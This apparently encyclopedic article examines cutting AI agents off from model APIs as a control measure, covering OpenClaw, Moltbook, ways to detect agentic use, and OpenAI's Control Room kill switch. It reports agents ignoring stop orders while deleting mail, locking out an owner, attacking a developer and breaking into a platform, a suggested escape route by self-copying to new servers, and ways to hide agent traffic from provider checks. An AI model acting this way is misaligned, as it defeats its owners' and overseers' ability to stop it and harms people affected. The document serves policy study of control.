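# Shutting down agentic API access as a policy measure against autonomous AI systems

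## How AI agents depend on model APIs, and what a shutdown would mean

Shutting down agentic API access means cutting AI agents off from the models they run on. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it take many steps towards a goal with little human supervision. In most agents, the software runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, while the model runs in the data centres of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The software sends requests to the model over the internet, and the company can refuse these requests, either by its own decision or under a government order. The measure is appealing because nobody has to seize any hardware.

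A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, adjusted during training so that the model turns input text into useful output text. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. For the most capable models, inference requires specialised chips that few users own, so companies called providers run the models and sell access to them, directly or through cloud resellers. Outside software sends requests to a model and receives its output through the model API (application programming interface). Each request carries an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to bill and lets the provider refuse one customer while still serving others.

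Piper (2026), in *Moltbook shows we won't pull the plug*, uses holiday planning to illustrate the difference between an agent and a chatbot. An agent asked to book a summer trip to Puerto Rico would check both spouses' calendars and the weather and buy the tickets, whereas a chatbot would only answer a question about Puerto Rico. The model inside the agent, like the one in a chatbot, can only produce output. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the actions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that the harness connects the model to files, accounts and software tools, and determines what actions the agent can take. To take an action, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in a set format for the harness to open a web page, run some code or do something else it supports.

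### One task, turn by turn

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice from last week and pay it. This would typically take five turns.

| Turn | The model, on the provider's servers, produces | The harness, on the user's machine, then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a tool call to search the mailbox for "plumber invoice" | logs in to the mailbox, runs the search and gets three messages |
| 2 | a tool call to open the attachment of the second message | opens the file and extracts the text: $480, due Friday, an account number |
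| 3 | a tool call to list recent payments to that account | queries the bank, which reports none |
| 4 | a tool call to pay $480 to that account | asks the user to confirm, if the user has set it up that way, and sends the order to the bank |
| 5 | a sentence reporting the payment, and no tool call | shows the user the sentence and ends the loop |

The model usually keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the harness resends the whole record each time (the user's request, the tool calls so far and their results), and the model produces the next step from it. The harness also holds the passwords, so the model has no direct access to the mailbox or the bank. Some providers also run a few tools, such as web search, on their own servers, and a customer who lost access to the API would lose those too.

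If the API stops responding after turn 3, the harness still has the invoice, the bank login and a working payment tool. An ordinary payment program would carry on, because a programmer had already written a rule to pay any unpaid bill. The harness has no such rule, and the instruction to pay would have come only from the model's output in turn 4. The harness gets an error message, retries a few times and stops, unless its owner has set up a second model as a fallback.

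The effect of a shutdown depends on its timing. If the API stops responding after turn 4 instead, the bank already has its order, and $480 leaves the account even though the user never gets the report. Anything the agent has started that runs without it also continues, such as a script working through a folder of files or a job that starts every night. Closing the API prevents new steps but doesn't undo earlier ones, and it can leave a task half finished, which hardly matters with a plumber's bill but could matter a lot with a company's customer database.

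### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The best-known agent software built this way is OpenClaw, an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger that appeared in November 2025 and was formerly called ClawdBot and Moltbot. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as an agent that runs locally on the owner's computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. It is most useful when it has full access to the owner's inbox, calendar, programs, browser and chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Governance by Design* (2026) puts its monthly users at more than two million as of March 2026, an estimate based on download figures and traffic on the code-sharing site GitHub.

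OpenClaw does not come with a model. *Agents Unleashed* lists its parts: a central gateway program, a set of plain text files that hold the agent's memory and rules of behaviour, and a connection to whichever AI API the owner picks. The defaults were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning Meta has published its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without Meta's help. Owners can also choose OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini or the Chinese model DeepSeek.

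Moltbook showed many of these agents at work in one place. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum on which only agents post, and he had his own OpenClaw agent write the code. To enrol an agent, its owner installs a "skill", a file of instructions that adds Moltbook to the agent's regular tasks. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the agent then fetches a page of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows them, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. If the model API closed, OpenClaw would still run on the owner's machine, but the visits would stop, because the instruction to fetch the page is itself a line of English in one of the agent's text files, and nothing on that machine can follow it without a model.

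It is harder to say how much of Moltbook would have gone quiet. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) lists Claude, GPT and Gemini as the typical models behind the agents, and Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that Claude powered many of them. In *Welcome to Moltbook* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took most of the agents to be copies of Claude Opus 4.5. None of the three gives a count. Mowshowitz also quotes a user whose agent ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model that can run without any provider if the agent's owner has the hardware. Still, if these impressions are roughly right, Anthropic alone could have silenced most of the forum, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together could have silenced nearly all of it. They had this power, even though none of them had built Moltbook, because the inference ran on their machines.

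A provider would also have fewer customer accounts to shut off than there are agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), but the security firm Wiz traced them to about 17,000 people, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. *Governance by Design* counted about 90,000 active agents over a three-week period. Providers see paying accounts, so a provider would have had only thousands of customers to deal with. Any shutdown would have missed the posters who were people running scripts, whom Moltbook could not tell apart from AI agents, according to a post by Wiz's Gal Nagli quoted in Fortune (2026).

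Anthropic exercised part of this control in April 2026, for commercial reasons. Until then, many owners had run OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude subscription at $20 a month. Late on a Friday, the company announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools, and Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes users scrambling over the weekend. The models stayed available to anyone who paid by use, through the API or an add-on. Boris Cherny of Anthropic cited capacity, since an agent that runs around the clock consumes far more inference than a person chatting. The episode shows how quickly a provider can change the terms for a whole class of agents. It is weaker evidence about an actual shutdown, because the agents could keep using the same models at a higher price. Even so, some users began to look at models they could run at home.

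### Why the provider's end matters

Several early cases suggest that owners cannot always stop their own agents, so the provider may need to do it. Krebs on Security reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched her OpenClaw agent mass-delete messages from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. She ordered it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer. Such an order only adds text to the input the model uses to produce its next step. Revoking the API key would have stopped the agent at its next request regardless of that text, though it would not have interrupted a deletion command already running on the computer.

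*Welcome to Moltbook* retells a story from the AI safety campaigner Kat Woods about an agent told to "save the environment". The agent flooded Moltbook with appeals to save water, and its owner reported that it had locked him out of his accounts. After four hours, a friend unplugged the small computer it ran on. Mowshowitz suspects that somebody staged the affair for attention and then perhaps lost control of it, so it proves little about how agents behave, but it does illustrate that unplugging a machine requires someone nearby who is willing to do it.

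Sometimes nobody knows whom to ask to stop an agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how an OpenClaw agent attacked him in a blog post after he rejected its code for a widely used software library. Days later the agent was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed it, though its operator eventually came forward. If the agent ran on a rented model, the provider had an account on file during that time. Owners may also not know that they have an agent. Krebs on Security describes another case, in which an attacker slipped OpenClaw into an update of a coding tool, which installed it on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

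One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that agents could already escape their owners permanently by copying their text files to a new server, installing OpenClaw there and opening their own accounts with Anthropic. The comment is meant as a warning and gives no evidence that an agent has done this. An agent that escaped this way would be out of its owner's reach, but it would depend on the API as much as before until it switched to an open-weight model on hardware that it had found a way to pay for.

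### The model API and everybody else's

Closing model APIs is a different measure from closing the APIs of banks, shops and mail services. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that an OpenClaw owner must supply API keys for the model and, separately, account credentials for each service the agent will use. Moltbook is one such service, and it issues each agent its own key for posting, as Okta's *Agents run amok* explains. If Moltbook cancels that key, the agent can no longer post but can still delete mail. If the model provider cancels the model key, the agent can do neither.

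Some online services have begun to block AI agents individually. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that Amazon has barred AI agents from its storefront in the file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, and that eBay's user agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents". In the autumn of 2026 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, announced a ban on outside agents in customers' accounts. Such a ban protects only the service that imposes it, but it covers every agent, including one that runs on an open-weight model on a private computer, which no model provider can cut off. Agents are hard to recognise, however, because they log in with the customer's own name and password. Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate*, drawing on reporting by Axios, describes banks struggling to tell whether a customer has authorised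 what an agent is doing.

Model providers can't tell from an API key who is using it, only which account it belongs to. Wiz found a publicly accessible Moltbook database containing private messages between agents and 1.5 million of the forum's own access tokens. Platformer reports that some of those messages contained OpenAI API keys in plain text. An agent running on a stolen key looks to the provider like the victim's agent. Cancelling the key stops that agent, but also stops the victim's software that uses the key.

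### Marcus's call for a recall

At the beginning of February 2026, Transformer's *Moltbook isn't an AI zoo. It's an unsecured AI biolab* reported that no US official was known to have commented on OpenClaw or Moltbook. By October there were many demands for action. The one that comes closest to an API shutdown is from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), published on 10 October after a New York Times report of an incident with Anthropic's agents, argues that nobody can trust current agents and that they should come off the market until the companies can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". Marcus wants the Trump administration to impose a temporary recall and dismisses its request for more disclosure as far too little.

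Unlike a car, an OpenClaw agent has no single manufacturer. Steinberger wrote the harness, Anthropic or another provider supplies the model, and the owner combines the two and gives the agent passwords. Copies of the harness are on many private machines, and nobody can recall them. The rented model is the only component a company can withdraw from all its users at once, so a recall of agents would most likely mean closing model APIs, although Marcus never mentions APIs. This would be easier than recalling cars in one respect, since owners would not have to bring anything in to have a part replaced.

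The repair is the harder part of Marcus's proposal. He gives no test for whether agents have been fixed, so a regulator could not specify when the "temporary" recall would end. He does not define "open-ended" either. The term surely covers OpenClaw, but it might or might not cover the invoice agent, which uses one mailbox and one bank, or a programmer's assistant that looks things up online. He names no legal power for the recall. He also refers only to agents on the market, which leaves out internal agents. Someone outside the provider operates a customer-run agent through the API, while the developer, or an evaluator with special access, runs an internal agent for research, training or testing. Internal agents at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

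Other proposals sound similar but would act on different parts of the system, and none asks providers to close their APIs to agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban the creation or deployment of artificial superintelligence, and Woods drew much the same conclusion from Moltbook in February. A pause alone would leave agents already in use running. Senator Mark Warner accepts that consumers will have agents, and wants duties of care, like those of a trustee, for agents that use people's bank accounts and credit cards. The AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their systems, as quoted in SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents*, but would not require them to use it. Homeland Security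 News Wire says organisations should give agents no access to their systems until a drill has shown that the agents stop when told to.

Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security company Evoke Security, thinks the approach is mistaken. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, he said that a universal switch is nearly impossible today because people have so many models and agents to choose from, and he compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises people to control their own agents and defend against other people's. His objection to a single switch for all agents seems right, but it applies less to a provider closing its own API. A provider can do that without anyone else's cooperation and, judging by Moltbook, could stop a large share of the agents in use at a given moment, though it is unclear how long they would stay stopped.

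### Four versions of the measure

Much of the disagreement is about what would close. A full shutdown would end agentic API access for all customers at once. People could still ask a chatbot questions, and a firm might still send single documents through the API for translation, but an agent processing invoices would get an error on its first call to the model. An order could bind one provider or all of them. Either way, each provider covered would have to separate agents from its other traffic or close the API to everyone.

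To shut down a single model, a provider doesn't have to sort agents from other users. It withdraws the model from everyone and leaves its other models running. One example is the US order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* condemned as reckless. The owner of the invoice agent would probably switch to another model, perhaps a slightly worse one, by changing a line in a settings file. Shutting down one model can therefore remove a particular level of capability, but it is a poor way to stop agents in general.

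If a provider removed agent features, the model would stay available but without the features that make it convenient to build on: the set format for tool calls, tools that run on the provider's servers, and sessions that last for hours. The invoice agent would break in its current form. But a tool call is only text in an agreed format, so a determined programmer could ask the model to write its next step in plain words and have the harness interpret them. Skilled users could therefore keep their agents running somewhat less reliably, while casual users would lose theirs.

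A targeted cut-off ends access for particular accounts, uses or capabilities while others continue. The provider might close the account behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh, or refuse requests that involve moving money, so that the invoice agent could still find the bill but its owner would have to pay it. This version does the least damage to everyone else, but it is the hardest for the provider to carry out, because the provider has to know what an agent is doing before it can choose which ones to stop.

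## Telling agent use apart from other use

A rule against agentic access needs a test for which requests are agentic. Agents and chat products commonly send requests to the same endpoint, the web address where a provider receives them, so the provider may be unable to tell a shop's customer-service chatbot from an OpenClaw agent using the same model by the address alone.

Documentation from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shows that agents and ordinary applications can use the same endpoint. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes one endpoint that can answer a plain question or let the model call the customer's code, search the web, operate a mouse and keyboard, or keep working in the background. Google's *Migrating to the Interactions API* recommends a single interface for all new work with its Gemini models. Google optimised it for agents, but it still accepts simple single-turn requests.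 API Evangelist's *Google Makes the Interactions API the Front Door to Gemini* (2026) quotes Google's description of it as "a single unified endpoint for Gemini models and agents". Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes tools as something the customer adds to a request.

A provider could tell agent use apart from other use by the features requested, the account's behaviour over time, the customer's declared purpose, or how autonomously the agent works.

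### Features requested

A features test, in which the provider refuses any request that includes tools, computer control or background running, is the easiest to run because these features are labelled in the request. It would stop the invoice agent at turn 1, along with OpenClaw and most coding agents in their present form.

Blocking tool calls would also stop a good deal of chat. In a piece about MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, the Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a ChatGPT user whose request for help preparing for a meeting may lead to calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. By August 2026, tool calls of this kind from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level.

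Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, used at least one tool, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT. If all Codex turns count as agent use and all ChatGPT turns as chat, a ban on tools would have missed about 40% of agent turns and blocked about 22% of chat turns. The products are only a rough guide to agent use, since ChatGPT can do agentic work and some people just talk to Codex, and the paper calls tool use "an imperfect proxy for agency". Fewer than 1% of the individual users active on either product had used Codex in the previous four weeks, so most individuals affected by such a ban would probably be ChatGPT users.

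Those figures leave out the API. Some API figures come from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. The software-business site SaaStr reports that, for one leading model family on OpenRouter, about 55% of requests included tools the model could call and 46% of completions ended in a tool call. An agent sends many requests per task (the invoice agent sends five, while a chatbot user might send one), so the share of customers who run agents could be much lower than these shares of requests. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from those who buy directly from a provider.

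*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of OpenRouter requests without seeing their text, much as a provider would if it sorted by request data alone. It found that tool calls were rising and that the average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, to more than 6,000. It concluded that the median request is now part of an "agent-like loop". This goes further than the evidence supports, because a person who pastes in a long contract and asks one question also sends a long prompt. The tool-call measure is better evidence, but it would also count the ChatGPT user preparing for a meeting.

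### Agents without the tool-calling feature

Disabling tool calling would not end agent use, because the software running an agent can also act on the model's plain-text output. Providers could shut off the tools that run on their own servers, but the customer's code runs all other tools, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains.

Suppose a provider refused every request that contained a tool description. The owner of the invoice agent could instead tell the model to end each reply with a line that begins with ACTION and states what to do next. The model would give some reasoning and then a line such as "ACTION search mailbox: plumber invoice". A few lines of code in the harness would pick out that line, run the search and paste the results into the next request as ordinary text. The exchange would look to the provider like a conversation about an invoice.

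The agent would fail somewhat more often, since the model might phrase a line in a way the harness couldn't read. A customer could reduce these errors by asking for output in JSON, a standard format for structured data that OpenAI's endpoint offers separately from tools. But ordinary software also uses JSON, for instance to extract names and dates from scanned forms, so a provider that disabled JSON output would break many programs that take no actions. If only plain text remained, the provider would have to read the replies and guess which ones a machine was going to act on. Even a perfect reader would struggle to classify a reply that contains a command, because a person might copy it into a terminal by hand.

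Some agents already split their work between models in a way that would hide them from a features test. SaaStr describes companies that use a leading model to make the plan, then send the tool calls to smaller, cheaper models, often Chinese open-weight ones. The leading model's provider might receive a request for a plan that includes no tools and return a few paragraphs of text.

### Behaviour over time

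A provider could ignore features and look for patterns of use: long runs, requests that arrive faster than anyone can type, and long stretches with no human message. This would catch an agent that acts on plain text as easily as one that uses tool calls. It would also catch a publisher that translates ten thousand pages overnight, even though the model does nothing but translate.

Run length is a weak signal of agent use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions in the company's public API and in Claude Code, its coding agent. The median Claude Code turn, measured from when the model starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A 45-minute limit would therefore have affected only about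 one in a thousand of the agent's turns.

Behaviour might identify the most intensive agent users fairly well but miss ordinary ones. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of Codex work in an average day, which is possible because several agents can run at once. The median employee ran 2.5 hours. Outside OpenAI, roughly two-thirds of Codex users never had two turns running at the same time during the week studied.

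The provider must also know which requests belong to the same run. Anthropic can link them in Claude Code, its own product, but says it has no reliable way to do so for requests to its API. A single request often contains part of the run's history, because the harness usually resends the whole record. A request late in the run may show forty tool calls since the last human message. However, a harness can shorten the record, divide the job among several agents or start a new conversation at each step. It is also hard to verify that a message came from a person. OpenAI's endpoint labels each message with a role, such as "user", but the harness sets the label, so a timer that sends "check the feed" every half hour can use the same label as a person.

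To find out how often people supervise agents, Anthropic had Claude read 998,481 tool calls from the public API with their surrounding context. Claude judged that a human was involved in 73% of them. That figure is probably too high, because in manual checks Claude was nearly always right when it found no human but sometimes saw one where there was none. It found human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex.

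In Claude Code, where Anthropic can see approvals directly, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each step to monitoring the work as a whole, which seems plausible for software, where a user can test the result. Under a rule that counted approvals, a beginner who clicks "yes" every time would be rated safer than an expert who watches closely and steps in.

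### Declared purpose

Providers could ask customers whether they are running an agent instead of guessing. OpenAI's *Create a model response* already includes an optional field for stating which cybersecurity access programme a request falls under, with "standard" and two versions of a programme called Daybreak as the choices. Providers could easily add a similar field for "agent" or "not an agent".

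Such a declaration would identify only the customers who answered honestly. It would work fairly well for large companies, which could lose their contracts if they lied, and badly for anyone using a stolen key or a throwaway account. Verifying customers' identities would make lying riskier, but providers have limited information about their users, and in June 2026 Anthropic could not even check its users' nationality.

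Honest declarations go out of date as well. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a reporter describes using Codex and Claude Code, which began as programmers' tools, to file expense reports, book hair appointments and report stolen packages. Someone who signed up for help with code and truthfully said so could be running a general-purpose agent a month later. A company that builds an app on a rented model may not know what its users do with it. If it declares every possible use as a precaution, a rule against agents will cut off all its users, including those who only ask questions.

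### Degree of autonomy

The tests above classify use only as agentic or not. A regulator might prefer to allow agents that check with people and restrict those that don't, which would require a scale of autonomy.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. The paper sets out five levels of autonomy, based on the role left to the user. The last column of the table applies them to the invoice agent.

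| Level | User's role | How the plumber gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work, and the agent helps when asked, for example by summarising the invoice |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the steps, and the user can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts but asks for advice, such as which bank account to use |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything and stops only when stuck or when the payment needs a sign-off |
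| 5 | Observer | The agent pays, and the user can only read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

A provider could not reliably apply this scale from request data. At turn 4 the model outputs a tool call to pay $480, and the harness either asks the owner to confirm or sends the money at once. The confirmation happens on the owner's machine, so the provider receives the same requests from a level 4 agent whose owner approves the payment as from an agent that never asks. Anthropic acknowledges in its own study that an agent that looks autonomous from the API may have its actions reviewed later by a human whom the company cannot see.

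Feng and colleagues would determine an agent's autonomy level by testing the whole agent in what they call an assisted evaluation, rather than inferring the level from its requests. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a standby user offers only approvals at first, then advice, then progressively more help until the agent passes. A clumsy agent would therefore receive a low level even if its owner lets it run unattended.

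An independent body could then issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate, and a provider could presumably ask to see it. But the certificate would cover a particular model, tools, instructions and working environment, and changing any of these could invalidate it. Certificates might suit a bank's customer-service agent, but an OpenClaw owner can rewrite the agent's rules at any time, so its certificate might soon be invalid.

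Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure and limit agency itself (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of text-producing model that runs these agents). They break it into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and patterns of decision across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it can proceed on reasonable assumptions without repeatedly asking for clarification.
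- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its approach when one fails.

Independent operation is close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy, so the two papers use "agency" for different things.

Boddy and Joseph would take their measurements inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. A linear probe is a simple formula, trained on examples, that estimates some property from those numbers. One probe would read, say, goal persistence, and a second would supply a direction in which to push it:

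h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers at a given layer, v is the direction that corresponds to more persistence, and α is the size of the push. A controller adjusts α until the reading matches a target between −1 and 1. Regulators could require low settings in sensitive industries or set a ceiling for everyone. Earlier researchers used the same technique to read and alter a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph had not tested it on agency when they made the proposal.

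A provider could not compute these readings from request data either. But because it runs the model, it could take them while producing each reply, without the customer's cooperation. The readings could miss the part of an agent's persistence that comes from the harness. If the provider turned down the model's persistence, a simple loop that resubmits a failed task every ten minutes could make up for it. The probes also couldn't show whether a person is checking the agent's work.

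Even an accurate autonomy score would be a poor guide to harm. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine checks that a computer system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A cap on autonomy would block the status checks but allow the chemical handling. The scores are rough, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulations, but autonomy and risk clearly diverge often enough that a provider concerned about harm would have to look for it directly.

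### What a good detector would do

Harmful accounts are presumably rare, so even an accurate detector may flag more harmless accounts than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 1,000,000 API accounts, and the owners of 100 of them use agents to do serious harm. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 harmful accounts and 9,999 others.

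The detector finds 95 of the 100 harmful accounts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent accounts, which is 9,999. If the provider suspends every flagged account, more than 99% of the suspended accounts will be innocent. For even half of the suspensions to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

Staff could review the flagged accounts before suspending any. At half an hour each, 10,094 accounts would take fifty people about two and a half weeks, and the harmful agents would keep running in the meantime. If the provider suspended the accounts first, thousands of businesses would be without access until staff cleared them. A second detector with the same error rates would cut the number of innocent accounts flagged to about 100 and still catch 90 of the harmful ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two detectors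 that read the same requests would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Outside information helps more. Suppose victims' reports narrow the search to 1,000 accounts, including 50 of the harmful ones. The same detector would find 47 or 48 of those 50 and wrongly flag about 10 innocent accounts. Targeted cut-offs therefore work much better when somebody has already noticed the harm than as a way to search all customers for it.

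A provider that shuts down all agentic access doesn't have to decide which agents are harmful, but it still has to decide which accounts run agents. Suppose 300,000 of the million do, and the provider has an agent detector with the same error rates. It would close 285,000 agent accounts and miss 15,000. It would also wrongly close 7,000 other accounts, so almost 98% of the closures would be correct. If the harmful agents were as easy to detect as the others, the shutdown would stop about 95 of them, the same number as the targeted cut-off, while closing 292,000 accounts instead of 10,000. In practice it might stop fewer, because people who intend harm have the most reason to make an agent look like a chatbot.

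To be sure of stopping all 100, the provider would have to close the API to everyone, including people running chatbots and translation jobs. Compared with the targeted cut-off, that would stop 5 more harmful accounts and close 989,901 more innocent ones, or nearly 200,000 for each extra harmful account stopped. A full closure would be far out of proportion if the five were sending spam, but it might be defensible if any of them could shut down a hospital network.

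## How a provider cuts off access

A provider can refuse a request almost instantly. Most of the delay in a cut-off comes before that, while nobody has noticed what the agent is doing or while people are deciding how to respond. A shorter delay follows the decision, because the order has to reach every server that runs the model and every company that resells it.

### Noticing and deciding

If the invoice agent malfunctioned and paid the plumber's $480 again every few minutes, the provider would receive correctly formatted tool calls to pay an invoice, much like those from a busy accounts department. The owner or the bank would probably raise the alarm first.

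Developers have been slow to notice or report what their own agents did. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, cites a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026, which went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by Gemini. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, though the company may have known about it sooner.

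In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together more than 400 people to discuss such incidents, and in November it published their views in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and logins may miss a change in a model's behaviour or a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants also warned that agents may fail faster than people can react.

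A company can act faster if it settles in advance what happens when nobody makes a decision. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to show that a security alert is false, and otherwise halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That seems a sensible default for research, where a mistaken stop wastes some computing time, but mistakenly stopping a customer's agent could break a pharmacy's ordering system. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. It may also be unclear who should decide. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut off AI that is built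 into business software.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, issued by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies want these organisations to plan their responses to particular scenarios, build systems that enforce the plan automatically, and have a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that shutdown policies should also cover failures of the monitors, because agents could otherwise keep running unmonitored.

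The guide only partly fits agents that customers run. The agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy agents, but they define an incident as significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. This excludes a case where a criminal tells an OpenClaw agent to empty other people's bank accounts, because the agent is following its operator's instructions. The provider would have at least as much reason to cut off that agent as one that acted without instructions.

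### From the order to the last reply

A stop order has to identify something the provider's servers can check, such as an API key, an account or a model. Revoking one key stops the software that uses it, but the customer may have other keys. Closing the account disables all of its keys, which also stops any harmless software that uses them. Blocking a model affects every account that uses it.

The servers may not all act on the order at once. Checking a central list of keys for every request could slow a large service down, so a server may cache a recent answer, which means storing it and reusing it briefly. Suppose a server confirms the invoice agent's key at 12:00:00 and keeps its answers for 30 seconds. If the provider revokes the key at 12:00:05, that server will still accept it until 12:00:30, which gives the agent enough time to make another payment.

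Some requests will already be in progress when the provider cuts off access. If the provider lets the model finish its reply, the reply may contain one more tool call, which the harness will carry out. Cutting the reply off partway avoids this, since the harness can't execute an incomplete tool call. The provider also has to cancel customers' background jobs on its servers, because those can continue without any new request.

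Cutting off access is more complicated when a customer reaches the model through another company. A company that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform identifies itself to Amazon. According to IT Brew, it can give each of its agents a separate identity there and revoke that identity if necessary. Anthropic has no key of its own to cancel, so it would have to ask Amazon to act against the customer or withdraw the model from Bedrock. With an intermediary such as OpenRouter, the provider may see only the intermediary's key, and revoking that key would cut off all of the intermediary's customers. A quick response therefore depends on agreements made beforehand. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and on what each vendor must do.

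### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI described a system it had built to stop its internal agents. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that runs inference, including agents running in training and evaluation, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It does not cover customers' agents. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that the servers OpenAI uses for outside customers are more centralised and already have their own systems for taking down a model.

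Control Room works much like an API key that OpenAI issues for a single job:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique ID from Control Room. A job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
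3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue, and produces output only if it may.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or an automated monitor sends its ID to Control Room with an order to terminate. The engine then refuses the job's requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code changes constantly and many teams write it. A stop button in each team's code would work only if every team built it properly and nobody broke it later. All the jobs have to go through the inference engines to get any output, and there are far fewer engines to maintain. A provider has control over customers' agents because they also need its inference engines to get output.

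The 35 seconds is a maximum. Caching causes the delay, which OpenAI says it is working to reduce to zero. The count starts when Control Room receives the order, so it leaves out the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. CIOL adds that the research program may keep running after the stop, although it can get no more output from a model. OpenAI has published no independent test results, so the 35 seconds is the company's own claim, although the design makes it plausible. OpenAI also hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms.

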